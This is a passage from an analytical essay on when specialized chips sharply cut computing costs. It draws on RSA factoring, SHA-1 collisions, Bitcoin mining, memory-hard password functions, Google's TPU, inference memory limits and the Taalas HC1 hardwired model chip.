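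Factoring on GPUs also had a precedent. An earlier paper, *Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units*, used a graphics card for one step of the work, while the several ordinary processors it assisted did the memory-intensive sieving. Lu moved the sieving and the matrix stage to GPUs as well. That takes a great deal of skilled programming, which was in effect the design cost of this route. AI agents reduced that cost, but it is hard to say by how much because nobody has measured how long the same work would have taken without them.

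Others have also used GPUs to factor smaller numbers. In July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, which runs entirely on GPUs, factored a 512-bit number in about 700 GPU-hours, or about $2,500 at Lu's price. In the mid-1990s, cryptographers thought breaking a key of that length would cost a few million dollars.

### The price of a 1024-bit key

No one has publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key. The usual estimate of the current cost is about $30 million, which published figures support. *Is RSA broken?* calculates that a 1024-bit number needs about 30 times the work of RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. At Lu's price, this would cost $28 million. Scaling up from Lu's run by the same rule gives $32 million. The rule describes how the work grows in theory and leaves out practical obstacles, above all the matrix stage, which is harder than sieving to divide among many machines. The real cost could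 well be higher, but it would still be within the budget of a large technology company or a government.

Finishing 900 GPU-years of work in one year would take 900 GPUs. At an illustrative $30,000 each, they would cost $27 million, against the $10 million that Shamir and Tromer expected TWIRL, a purpose-built machine, to cost. Hardware bought for AI is thus within a factor of three of that estimate, though it came 23 years later and uses much better chips. A TWIRL made with today's chips would presumably cost far less than $10 million, if it worked, but an attacker would have to pay for the design and wait for the machine, whereas the GPUs are already in use.

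Better algorithms are also reducing the computation needed. In September 2026, Schneier's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* described an attack that forges 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. It takes 1,380 core-years, or about $120,000 at a cent per core-hour. The attack is much narrower than factoring, since it does not reveal the private key and works only on signatures that lack the standard formatting. Two months later, Kovacs reported Google DeepMind results that made both forging and factoring cheaper at this key length.

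None of this endangers the longer keys now in use. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that a 2048-bit key would take about ten billion times the effort of RSA-260. At Lu's price, that is some $4 quadrillion, dozens of times the yearly output of the world economy. A factor of ten from better hardware hardly matters against a margin of that size, whereas for 1024-bit keys it decides who can afford the attack. (Quantum computers would change the calculation for both.)

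### SHA-1 and a forecast that nearly worked

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A digital signature covers the fingerprint, so a forger who can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint can get the first signed and attach the signature to the second. Two files with the same fingerprint are called a collision. SHA-1, which NIST published in 1995, has 160-bit fingerprints, and finding a collision by trial and error takes about 2⁸⁰ calculations. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu found a method that needed only 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer. Nobody could yet afford to carry it out, but an actual collision could now be expected once someone had enough time and money to compute it.

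In October 2012 Bruce Schneier published an estimate of how much it would cost to find a collision in the SHA-1 hash function. Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel, had calculated the cost of running the best attack then known, by Marc Stevens, on rented general-purpose servers, assuming that computing would continue to get cheaper at its historical rate. He estimated $2.77 million in 2012, $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 and $43,000 in 2021. Schneier concluded that organized criminals could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project by 2021.

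Stevens and colleagues at the Dutch research institute CWI and at Google produced the first public collision in February 2017. Their computation took the equivalent of 6,500 years on one CPU and 110 years on one GPU. They estimated that the more expensive of its two phases would have cost $560,000 on Amazon's GPUs at the standard rate, or $110,000 for a buyer who waited for cheap spare capacity. Walker's figures imply about $280,000 for 2017, which falls between the two estimates.

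Three years later, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the price of a collision at $11,000. Walker's figures imply about $70,000 in 2020, roughly six times their estimate. The attack they carried out was harder, because it lets the forger choose how each of the two files begins, which makes it more useful for impersonating someone. It ran for two months on 900 rented gaming GPUs and cost them about $75,000, some of it wasted on preparation.

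So the forecast was close in 2017, because two errors canceled out, and too high in 2020. The 2017 collision took about 2⁶³ calculations, over eight times the 2⁶⁰ that Walker had assumed, but Stevens's team did most of them on GPUs, where each one cost much less than on the servers in the forecast. By 2020, Leurent and Peyrin had cut the work about elevenfold, so Walker's low estimate of the work no longer offset his high estimate of the cost per calculation.

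Even so, the forecast was good enough to act on. Readers in 2012 could see that SHA-1 signatures had perhaps five years left, and the companies that run the web's security roughly kept to that timetable. The firms that issue certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, stopped signing new ones with SHA-1 at the start of 2016. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting existing SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a few weeks before the collision. DES users had no comparable schedule, and many were still installing DES when EFF's machine found a key.

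Nobody seems to have built a chip specifically for finding SHA-1 collisions, plausibly because a forger usually needs only one. By the formula from the password example, if a collision costs $11,000 on rented GPUs and a chip costs $5 million to design, the chip pays for itself only after more than 450 collisions, even if running it is free.

### Bitcoin, where someone always pays for the design

Bitcoin miners, by contrast, need as many hashes as they can get. Mining is a lottery in which computers calculate hashes until one of them gets a result below a set target. The hash function is SHA-256, a relative of SHA-1. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared record and receives new bitcoins. The chance of winning is proportional to the number of hashes calculated, so a miner who can calculate each one more cheaply earns more until others can do the same.

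Bitcoin's anonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, described the system in 2008 as "essentially one-CPU-one-vote". This assumed that no participant could calculate hashes much more cheaply than the owner of an ordinary computer. The assumption held for less than two years. Miners moved to GPUs in 2010, to FPGAs in 2011 and to purpose-built chips at the start of 2013. The table lists typical machines of each kind, with approximate figures from manufacturers and miners.

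| Machine | Hashes per second | Power | Million hashes per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel Core i7-990X, 2011) | 33 million | 130 W | 0.25 |
| GPU (AMD Radeon HD 5870, 2009) | 400 million | 188 W | 2.1 |
| FPGA board (Icarus, about 2012) | 380 million | 19 W | 20 |
| Purpose-built (Avalon, 2013) | 66 billion | 620 W | 107 |
| Purpose-built (Antminer S9, 2016) | 14 trillion | 1,370 W | 10,000 |
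| Purpose-built (Antminer S21, 2023) | 200 trillion | 3,500 W | 57,000 |

Energy per hash matters most in mining because the machines run day and night and electricity soon becomes the main expense. GPUs were about eight times as energy-efficient as the CPU, and FPGAs about ten times as efficient as GPUs. The first purpose-built machine was only five times as efficient as the FPGA, but it was much faster for the money. One Avalon machine, which sold for $1,299, hashed as fast as about 165 of the GPUs.

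The largest jump in mining efficiency, a factor of nearly 100, came between the first purpose-built machine and the Antminer S9, three and a half years later. Avalon's engineers had built the first machine's chips with a manufacturing process about ten years out of date, which kept the design cost low. The first batch was only 300 machines, and customers paid in advance, so less than $400,000 in orders was enough to bring purpose-built mining chips to market. Once those chips proved profitable, manufacturers could justify the much higher design costs of modern processes, and they caught up with the rest of the chip industry in a few years. With those easy gains used up, efficiency rose about 5.7-fold from 2016 to 2023, or 28% a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year for the price-performance of AI chips.

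The gain measured on the first specialized chip can therefore greatly understate the eventual gain. In early 2013, a comparison of Avalon's machine with an FPGA board might have suggested that purpose-built chips cut energy use by a factor of five. Most of the saving was still to come, and it came quickly because money from the first cheap chip had paid for the next one.

The world's Bitcoin miners calculated about 20 trillion hashes a second at the start of 2013 and about 10,000 trillion by the end. The new chips were only partly responsible, since the price of a bitcoin also rose more than fiftyfold that year and drew in a lot of money. New blocks still did not arrive much faster, because Bitcoin's software adjusts the target about every two weeks so that a block takes ten minutes on average. Cheaper hashing therefore did not break the system as cheap key searches broke DES, but it did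 end Nakamoto's "one-CPU-one-vote", because anyone still mining with an ordinary computer spent more on electricity than they earned.

### Making the specialized chip pointless

Repeated scrambling does not protect passwords against purpose-built chips, so in a 2009 paper Percival proposed a function called scrypt, which needs a large amount of memory for each guess as well as many calculations. A chip designer can shrink a calculating circuit and fit thousands of copies on one chip, but memory takes up about as much space for an attacker as for anyone else, and the memory in ordinary computers is already mass-produced very cheaply.

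Percival roughly estimated, using the same method for both, that cracking a random eight-character password would cost $18,000 with the conventional function and $4.8 million with scrypt, which also caused a shorter delay at login.

Designers of digital currencies took up the idea, hoping to keep mining open to ordinary computers. Litecoin, launched in 2011, replaced Bitcoin's hash function with scrypt but set the memory requirement at 128 kilobytes, whereas Percival had recommended 16 megabytes for logins. So little memory made it easy for every computer on the network to check new blocks, but it could also fit on a chip. Manufacturers were selling purpose-built Litecoin miners by 2014, and by 2017 a machine like Bitmain's Antminer L3+ did roughly 200 times as many hashes per joule as a good gaming GPU of 2013. Part of that gap came from four years of general progress in chips, but most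 of it came from specialization.

Functions that needed more memory gave purpose-built chips less of an advantage. Zcash, launched in 2016, used a function designed to need over a hundred megabytes. Bitmain's first machine for it, in 2018, was about ten times as efficient as a GPU. Ethereum's function made miners read constantly from a data set that had grown past two gigabytes by 2018, so their speed depended on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. The purpose-built miner that Bitmain released for it that year was hardly more efficient than a good GPU. Later models did better, by perhaps a factor of three, before Ethereum ended mining in 2022. Purpose-built chips still appeared in every case where there was enough money to be made. Three currencies are a small sample, and they differed in more than memory, but the pattern fits Percival's reasoning.

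Some developers have instead relied on the cost of designing a chip to deter manufacturers. In April 2018, soon after Bitmain announced a chip for mining Monero, Monero changed its mining function, which made the chip useless for that purpose. A manufacturer that expects another change has to recover the whole design cost within months. This approach works only where one group can replace the function everywhere at once, which the government could not do with DES.

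For passwords, the successor to scrypt is Argon2, which won an international competition in 2015. The internet standard that describes it recommends two gigabytes of memory per login, or 64 megabytes where memory is scarce. No purpose-built Argon2 cracker is on public sale, but this is limited evidence that Argon2 resists specialized hardware, because password thieves would not advertise a cracker and the market for such a chip is much smaller than the market for mining chips. The defender also needs the memory. A website that handles a hundred logins at once needs 200 gigabytes to follow the stronger recommendation, which is why many choose the weaker one.

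### Purpose-built, repurposed, gradual

These cases fall into three patterns, and the differences between them have mostly to do with who pays the design cost.

In the purpose-built pattern, somebody pays to design a chip for one job. EFF did so to prove a point about DES, and Bitcoin's miners did so for profit. Costs can fall by a factor of thousands, but only if a buyer has a strong motive, and that motive can be lacking for decades, as it apparently was with TWIRL. Chips built for profit tend to be sold openly, so a regulator can read their specifications, but a secret buyer leaves a regulator much less to examine.

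The factoring records of 2026 were set on repurposed hardware. Bitcoin miners had also repurposed hardware in 2010, when they turned to GPUs that gamers had paid for. In such cases, another industry has already paid for the design. The gain per dollar is usually modest, perhaps tenfold, but the hardware exists in huge numbers and one programmer can start using it within weeks. An analyst watching for orders of factoring chips between 2020 and 2026 would have seen none, although data centers were filling with the machines that would break the record. The total stock of GPUs, considered together with the difficulty of moving the software to them, was a better warning sign.

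The cost of attacking SHA-1 fell gradually. Its attackers also used GPUs, but they improved the method and the hardware in many steps and published most of them, so no single step was a surprise. The 2012 forecast was off by a factor of six after eight years. An error of that size is tolerable if a safeguard's owners plan to retire it early, but dangerous if they plan to keep using it until just before it is expected to become unsafe.

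## Why specialized chips are cheaper and when they get built

Purpose-built chips made a DES key search at least 6,600 times cheaper, whereas moving factoring software to GPUs cut the cost by a factor of perhaps ten. A specialized chip can save only the energy and silicon that the older chip wastes, so the size of the gain depends on the older chip. Whether anyone builds the new chip depends on how much work there is for it to do.

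### Where the energy goes

To add two numbers, a general-purpose chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. It then fetches the two numbers, adds them, stores the result and works out which instruction comes next. It repeats these steps for every instruction.

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips*, compared the energy that general-purpose and purpose-built chips use to compress high-definition video. The general-purpose chip, which had four processors, used 500 times as much energy per frame. Each of its instructions took about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the arithmetic itself, on short whole numbers, needed less than one.

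A chip with only one job doesn't need instructions, because its designers can wire in the sequence of steps. But Hameed and colleagues found that eliminating instruction fetching and decoding would, on its own, improve efficiency by less than a third, while eliminating everything except the arithmetic circuits would improve it 20-fold. The remaining factor of 25 has to come from arithmetic circuits that fit the task more closely, for example by handling only short numbers.

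They then modified the general-purpose design in stages. Letting one instruction act on many numbers at once, as GPUs do, cut energy use tenfold, but about 90% of the remaining energy still went to overhead. The largest gains came from adding special units for each part of the job. One part is searching the previous picture for a block of pixels that matches a block in the current one. For this search, they added a grid of circuits that compares 256 pairs of pixels at once, with storage right beside it so that the chip fetches each pixel once and uses it many times. With units like these, the modified chip used at most three times as much energy as the purpose-built chip.

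The energy savings varied widely between steps of the task. Steps that repeat the same operation on many pixels used 60 to 350 times less energy. The last step, in which each calculation depends on the one before, used only eight times less. Hameed and colleagues also warned that custom hardware makes little difference when reading memory uses most of the energy, since a purpose-built chip has to read the same data.

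### Google's first AI chip

Google applied the same ideas to neural networks in its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes a chip built around a grid of 65,536 identical circuits, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The model's parameters stay in the grid while data pass from one circuit to the next, so the chip uses its internal memory much less often. The numbers are 8-bit integers, which are usually precise enough for inference. Multiplying two of them can take a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area needed for 16-bit numbers with fractional parts. Control circuitry takes up just 2% of the chip.

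On Google's own programs, the TPU was about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPU and GPU it was compared with. The paper's best-known energy figure, 30 to 80 times the performance per watt, leaves out the power used by the ordinary server the chips need. When whole servers are counted, the TPU's performance per watt was 17 to 34 times the CPU's and 14 to 16 times the GPU's.

Google made these measurements of its own chip, using power as a stand-in for cost because it would not publish its prices. The GPU, Nvidia's K80, was also poorly suited to the work. One program had to respond within seven milliseconds, which left too little time to group many requests together, so the GPU ran at 37% of its top speed. Across six programs, the TPU's advantage over the GPU ranged from none to 60-fold. Still, an energy advantage of about 15-fold over an existing GPU is a useful reference point, and it is far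 below the gain in the DES case.

### One large step, then smaller ones

Later generations of a purpose-built chip also improve, but mostly because their transistors are better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, used data sheets for more than 2,600 CPUs and GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should become from better transistors alone. They attributed any further improvement to specialization.

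Bitcoin mining was their clearest case. Per square millimeter of silicon, the best purpose-built mining chip calculated about 600,000 times as many hashes as an old desktop CPU. The move from the CPU to the first purpose-built chip accounts for a factor of about 1,000, and later improvements in purpose-built chips account for a factor of almost 600. Better transistors explain a factor of 300 of that later improvement, and better design explains a factor of only two. This fits the rapid catch-up that followed the first Avalon miner.

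Chips for decoding video showed the same pattern. The best was 64 times as fast as the earliest, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff found no gain from specialization after accounting for better transistors. Image-recognition networks on FPGAs were an exception. Their gains from specialization reached up to sixfold within a few years because researchers were still finding better ways to do the calculation. On the SIGARCH blog, Fuchs and Wentzlaff pointed out that the traits that suit a task to a custom chip, such as being fixed and well understood, also limit how much later designs can improve on it.

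The first move to a new kind of chip is therefore the main risk for anyone relying on a cost assumption. After that, costs fall roughly as fast as chip manufacturing improves, though they fall faster for a while if the first chip used an old process.

### Why memory limits text generation

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the processor multiplies the model's parameters by numbers that represent the text so far. A large model's parameters don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the processor has to read them from separate memory chips again for every token.

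Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). Accelerators keep such models in high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Eight stacks of the type introduced in 2023 can supply at most about 10 terabytes a second, according to figures in Ma and Patterson (2026), *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. At that rate, reading the whole model, which the accelerator must do for each token when serving one user, takes 14 milliseconds. This limits it to about 71 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic.

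Meanwhile, most of the arithmetic circuits would be idle. Each parameter requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and occupies two bytes, so the chip performs one operation for every byte it reads. *PAT* (2025) reports that Nvidia's B200 GPU can perform 312 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, up from 139 for the older V100. With a single user, the B200 would use about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

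Operators get around this by processing many users' requests together in a batch, so that they read each parameter once for the whole batch. *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization* (2026) derives the effect for a model's final layer, and the same reasoning gives a simple estimate for all the parameters:

time per token = the larger of (N × b) / (B × M) and (2 × N) / C

N is the number of parameters, b the bytes per parameter, B the number of requests in the batch, M the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and C the operations the chip can perform per second. The first term is the time spent reading memory, split across the requests in the batch, and the second is the time spent on arithmetic. Doubling the batch halves the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With two-byte parameters, the two terms are equal on the B200 when the batch is about 312 requests, and beyond that only faster arithmetic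 helps.

In practice, operators can't always use batches that large. Users want quick answers, and *Inference economics of language models* (2025) treats the choice of batch size as a trade-off between speed and cost per token. Each conversation also has its own stored record of the text so far, which the chip rereads for every token and can't share between users. By Patel and Singh's formula, this record would be 43 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B after 128,000 tokens. With four conversations of that length, the chip would have to read more data from the records than from the parameters.

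Adding arithmetic circuits does little for a chip limited by memory bandwidth. When Jouppi and colleagues modeled changes to the first TPU, quadrupling its memory bandwidth made it three times as fast on average, while quadrupling its clock speed did little. Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. Ma and Patterson report that the speed of one type of arithmetic on Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while bandwidth rose 17-fold. The price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025.

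To make text generation much cheaper, a purpose-built chip must therefore read less data or move it a shorter distance. Storing parameters in fewer bits helps because a four-bit parameter takes a quarter as long to read as a 16-bit one. Training is different because it processes many tokens at once and uses each parameter many times each time it is read. Ma and Patterson say the same of the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, which they describe as often limited by arithmetic.

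### When a chip pays for itself

A purpose-built chip saves its owner money once the savings have covered the design cost:

break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per unit of work

Suppose a chip costs $30 million to design and lowers the cost of generating a million tokens from $1.00 to $0.10. It saves $0.90 per million tokens, so it breaks even after about 33 trillion tokens. A service that generates 100 billion tokens a day would reach that point in 11 months, while one that generates a billion a day would need 91 years.

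The owner also has to reach that volume before the chip is out of date. Kshirsagar, in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, puts the useful life of an AI chip at one to three years, citing heavy wear and the release of better chips. His evidence on wear includes an estimate from one unnamed Google architect. The companies that own the chips, however, spread their cost over five or six years. In the example, a two-year life would require about 46 billion tokens a day and a six-year life about 15 billion.

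GPUs also get cheaper while engineers are designing the new chip. If the work took two years and GPUs improved by 49% a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate, the $1.00 would fall to about $0.45. The saving would be $0.35, and the break-even volume would rise to 86 trillion tokens. Rapid progress in general-purpose hardware used to discourage specialization for this reason, and slower progress encourages it.

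Published design costs vary widely. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies for a fairly large chip on the 2-nanometer process, one of the most advanced. Software accounts for about $314 million of the total and checking the design for about $154 million. At a saving of $0.90 per million tokens, chips of this design would need to produce about 800 trillion tokens to recover the design cost.

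That figure is probably too high for many projects. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that the figure assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse, and that start-ups in particular find cheaper ways to work. IBS has also lowered earlier estimates. According to ALLPCB, its figure for the 16- and 14-nanometer processes fell from about $310 million to $106 million, and its figure for the older 28-nanometer process, which Google used for its first TPU, fell from about $85 million to $51 million.

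Preparing a finished design for manufacture, which includes making the masks, is a smaller part of the total cost but a risky one. Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* reports that this step costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months for a 3-nanometer chip. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to find the fault and pay for the step again.

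Google's history shows how the decision to build a specialized chip depends on the expected volume of computation. Its engineers had discussed specialized hardware since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run on spare capacity in its data centers at almost no cost. In 2013 they calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google would need twice as many data centers. The company then designed, built and installed its specialized chip, the TPU, in 15 months.

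The break-even formula applies only to buyers who want to save money and have an alternative. EFF did not expect to recover the cost of its DES machine. An intelligence agency, or a country that can't buy GPUs, might pay for a chip that no business could justify.

### Five conditions for a sudden fall

The cost of a computation is likely to fall suddenly if five conditions all hold. The task must stay fixed long enough for engineers to design a chip and for its owner to use it. The work must divide easily among many circuits, and existing hardware must be so inefficient at it that a large gain is possible. Somebody must be able to afford the design, and a manufacturer must be willing and able to make the chip. Breaking DES encryption met all five conditions by the 1990s, but AI meets some of them only in part.

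AI models change far more often than encryption standards do. In July 2016, two older kinds of neural network made up 90% of the first TPU's work, while today's language models use a newer design, the transformer. According to Ma and Patterson, the start-ups Cerebras and Groq originally designed chips that held everything in fast memory on the processor. Language models soon outgrew that memory, so both companies had to add external memory. Newer models that generate a whole output at once and then refine it may move the bottleneck again, because they need more arithmetic rather than more bandwidth.

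However, most of these models still depend on multiplying large grids of numbers, so a chip that does this well can outlast any one model. Google designed the TPU to have that flexibility. Some models also stay in use for years, and nobody can withdraw published parameters that people have already downloaded. A user satisfied with an old model could keep running it on a chip made for it. The most extreme version is a hardwired model chip, which has one model's parameters built into its circuits. It would not have to read them from memory, but it would be useless for any other model.

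Inference is easier to divide among machines than training. Different users' requests can run on separate machines, much as DES chips could search separate ranges of keys. A single request is harder to divide because each token depends on the ones before it, and a large model needs several chips that constantly exchange data. Training needs many more chips working closely together. Purpose-built hardware can still help with training, but designers have to improve the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves.

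AI differs most from DES in how much specialization can still gain. The workstations in the 1997 contest were general-purpose machines, but today's data-center GPUs contain special units for multiplying grids of numbers, so they have already captured much of the gain that the first TPU achieved. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI finalizing custom AI chip design ahead of 2026 launch* relays a report that OpenAI's first chip would use the same type of grid of arithmetic units and the same high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's chips. OpenAI was free to choose a radically different design but apparently didn't see a better one that it was ready to build.

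The best reply is that moving data is still wasteful. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching 64 bits from external memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. A design that avoided most of this traffic could save a lot, especially for small batches, where GPUs leave nearly all their arithmetic circuits idle. For large batches, each read of the parameters already serves many users, so the possible saving is smaller. A further gain of several thousandfold over GPUs looks unlikely for a chip that can run many models, but gains of tenfold or more on particular kinds of work are plausible.

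Most small groups cannot afford to design a chip. EFF's entire project cost under $250,000, less than 1% of the lowest design estimate above. The largest AI companies can afford even $725 million. A company that spent $10 billion a year on inference (an invented figure) would recover that amount in a year if the chip cut its inference spending by just over 7%. Kshirsagar describes an agreement between OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom to develop custom chips for data centers that would draw 10 gigawatts, which would need enough chips to spread the design cost widely. Small groups could benefit without paying for a design if the owners sold the chips or rented them out.

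Access to a factory is a tighter limit. TechSpot reports an IBS estimate of $28 billion for a factory that can make 2-nanometer chips. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, notes that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. A new design has to compete for space in these factories with the GPUs it would replace. It may also have to compete for high-bandwidth memory, which Patel and Singh, citing the International Energy Agency, expect to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027.

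Older factories are easier to use, and a specialized design can make up for an older manufacturing process. The first TPU far outperformed a CPU made on a newer process. It also beat a GPU, but that GPU was made on the same 28-nanometer process, and a chip from an older factory would now have to compete with GPUs that have both specialized circuits and the latest manufacturing. A buyer who needed only a few thousand chips, as EFF did, might accept that disadvantage. Lowering the price of AI for everyone would take far more chips, and because factory space and memory are limited, costs would fall over months or years.

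## How much AI accelerators have cut costs so far

The most direct way to avoid moving a model's parameters is to build them into the chip. In February 2026 Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, unveiled the HC1, a hardwired model chip that runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model Meta released in 2024. Bajic, the company's co-founder, wrote in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the fastest rival. He added that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. An outside test supports the speed claim, but speed for one user is a poor guide to the cost of a token.

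### The HC1

The HC1 needs no high-bandwidth memory because its parameters are built into its circuits. It also needs no liquid cooling. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 6-nanometer process, which is well behind the newest. The chip covers 815 square millimeters, about the same area as Nvidia's H100.

The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, a newsletter article by a contractor for Taalas, puts the chip's power use at about 250 watts. A commenter in *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, a Hacker News discussion that sidnarsipur started, presumed it was 200 watts.

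The table shows how many tokens a second one user receives from different chips running the same model.

| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 230 | Nvidia |
| Groq | 609 | Artificial Analysis, an independent tester |
| SambaNova | 916 | Artificial Analysis |
| Cerebras | 1,936 | Artificial Analysis |
| Taalas HC1 | about 17,000 | Taalas |

Taalas made the comparison with about 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which is a short exchange. It also tested Nvidia's newer B200, and ITdaily used the result in its headline, *28 times faster than Nvidia B200*. heise online got almost 16,000 tokens a second from the public chatbot that runs on the HC1. Taalas's claims about cost and power had no such outside check at launch.

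The speed comes with a loss of quality. To fit the model on one chip, Taalas stored its parameters in a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and Bajic acknowledged that the answers are somewhat worse than those of the same model on a GPU. The Kaitchup agreed that the loss is clear. A GPU can also run a model with fewer bits per parameter, so part of the HC1's advantage comes from compression that doesn't require a hardwired chip. The model was modest to begin with, and a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap hobbyist computer.

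After an HC1 is made, its owner can still train the model for a special task and choose how much text it considers at once, but can't replace it with a better model. These changes are possible because the chip has some ordinary memory, which holds the record of each conversation and any adapters (small sets of extra parameters that adjust how the model behaves).

To run a different model, the owner has to buy different chips. Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into working hardware in two months, while a new AI chip usually takes a year or more to design. It reportedly changes only two of the chip's layers for each model. But Llama 3.1, the model built into its first product, the HC1, was already more than a year and a half old when the chip appeared.

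Taalas also spent only $30 million on the project, with a staff of 24, whereas International Business Strategies estimates that a typical chip design costs $51 million even on the much older 28-nanometer process.

It is less certain that the method works for large models. DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would need about 30 chips. Taalas gives figures of 12,000 tokens a second per user and 7.6 cents per million tokens for this model. Zuhair, a reporter for the hardware site Wccftech, wrote that the company had already achieved this speed, but The Kaitchup labels the figures a simulation. Taalas planned to follow the HC1 with a mid-sized reasoning model in the spring of 2026 and a frontier model on a second-generation chip in the winter.

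The chipmaker AMD announced an agreement to buy the technology in August 2026 and completed the purchase on November 17. A Korean news report by 박 (2026), *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, gives the price as about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on meeting certain conditions. AMD intends to include the technology in its plans for future accelerators and to build systems that combine it with its GPUs. An experienced chip company's outright commitment of about $1.5 billion is good evidence that the method works, but little evidence of how much it saves.

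### Speed for one user and cost per token

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests inference hardware, distinguishes the speed at which one user receives tokens from throughput, the number of tokens a GPU produces each second for all its users. Throughput largely determines the cost per token. According to Tom's Hardware, GPUs achieve high throughput by batching many clients' requests.

A comparison of single-user speeds therefore shows the GPU at its least economical. The Kaitchup puts the HC1's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens. For the GPU, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price customers were paying to rent an H100 in mid-October. The table applies that price first to a GPU with one user, then to a GPU with an illustrative load of 100 users at 150 tokens a second each.

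| | GPU, one user | GPU, 100 users | HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | 230 | 150 | 17,000 |
| Total output (tokens per second) | 230 | 15,000 | at least 17,000 |
| Cost per million tokens | $3.31 | 5.1 cents | 0.75 cents |
| Cost relative to the HC1 | 440 times | 7 times | 1 |

The same two chips can thus appear to differ in cost by a factor of 440 or a factor of seven. The smaller figure is the better guide for a busy service, but it probably still overstates the HC1's advantage, because the GPU's rental price includes its owner's profit, while the HC1 figure is a production cost from someone who worked with the company. Two other factors could make the gap larger: the single-user speed is for the H200, a somewhat faster version of the H100, and a GPU with fewer than 100 customers would do worse than the middle column shows.

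The Kaitchup also compared the HC1's production cost with the 10 cents per million tokens that Cerebras charged for the same model, and concluded that the HC1 was 13 times cheaper. This comparison, too, is between a production cost and a selling price. Together, the figures suggest that costs fell several-fold, perhaps tenfold, for a small model at reduced quality.

Even a large percentage saving on such cheap tokens is only a few cents per million. If the HC1 saves 4.3 cents per million tokens and its quoted cost excludes the $30 million that Taalas spent, the company would need to produce about 700 trillion tokens to recover that money. At 17,000 tokens a second per chip, that would take roughly 1,300 chips running nonstop for a year. A large data-center company could easily use that many chips, but a small group of users could not.

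The speed of 17,000 tokens a second is valuable in itself to someone who needs answers immediately. A program that works through a long chain of reasoning could finish in a second instead of a minute, and a GPU can't achieve that by batching requests.

### A design for a larger model

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) describes how to hardwire a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters and is free to download. The researchers, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and several partner institutions, completed a detailed circuit layout and simulated its performance, but they did not make a chip.

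The main obstacle was the cost of masks. Every part of a hardwired chip is different because the parameters differ, so the straightforward design would need more than 200 separate sets of masks, costing over $6 billion.

A 4-bit parameter can have only 16 values, which lets the design use fewer multiplications. To calculate one output, a layer of this network multiplies each of 2,880 inputs by its own parameter and adds up the results. The design instead sends each input along a wire to one of 16 regions, according to the value of its parameter. The parameters exist only as the routes of these wires. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the sum once by their shared parameter value, so 16 multiplications replace 2,880.

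Wires take up much less room than multiplying circuits, so the model needs only 16 chips. Liu and colleagues also confine the parameter-carrying wires to a few upper layers, which lets all 16 chips share 60 of their 70 masks, including the most expensive ones. They estimate that this reduces the cost of the masks from $480 million to $65 million. The whole first system would cost $184 million to develop, and a later version with new parameters would cost $44.3 million if the model's structure stayed the same.

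The estimates for other models are $38 million for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, $353 million for DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, and $462 million for Kimi K2 with 1 trillion. Taalas spent $30 million on an 8-billion-parameter chip, which makes the lowest estimate believable, although Taalas used an older process and a different design. Nobody has yet tested the higher estimates.

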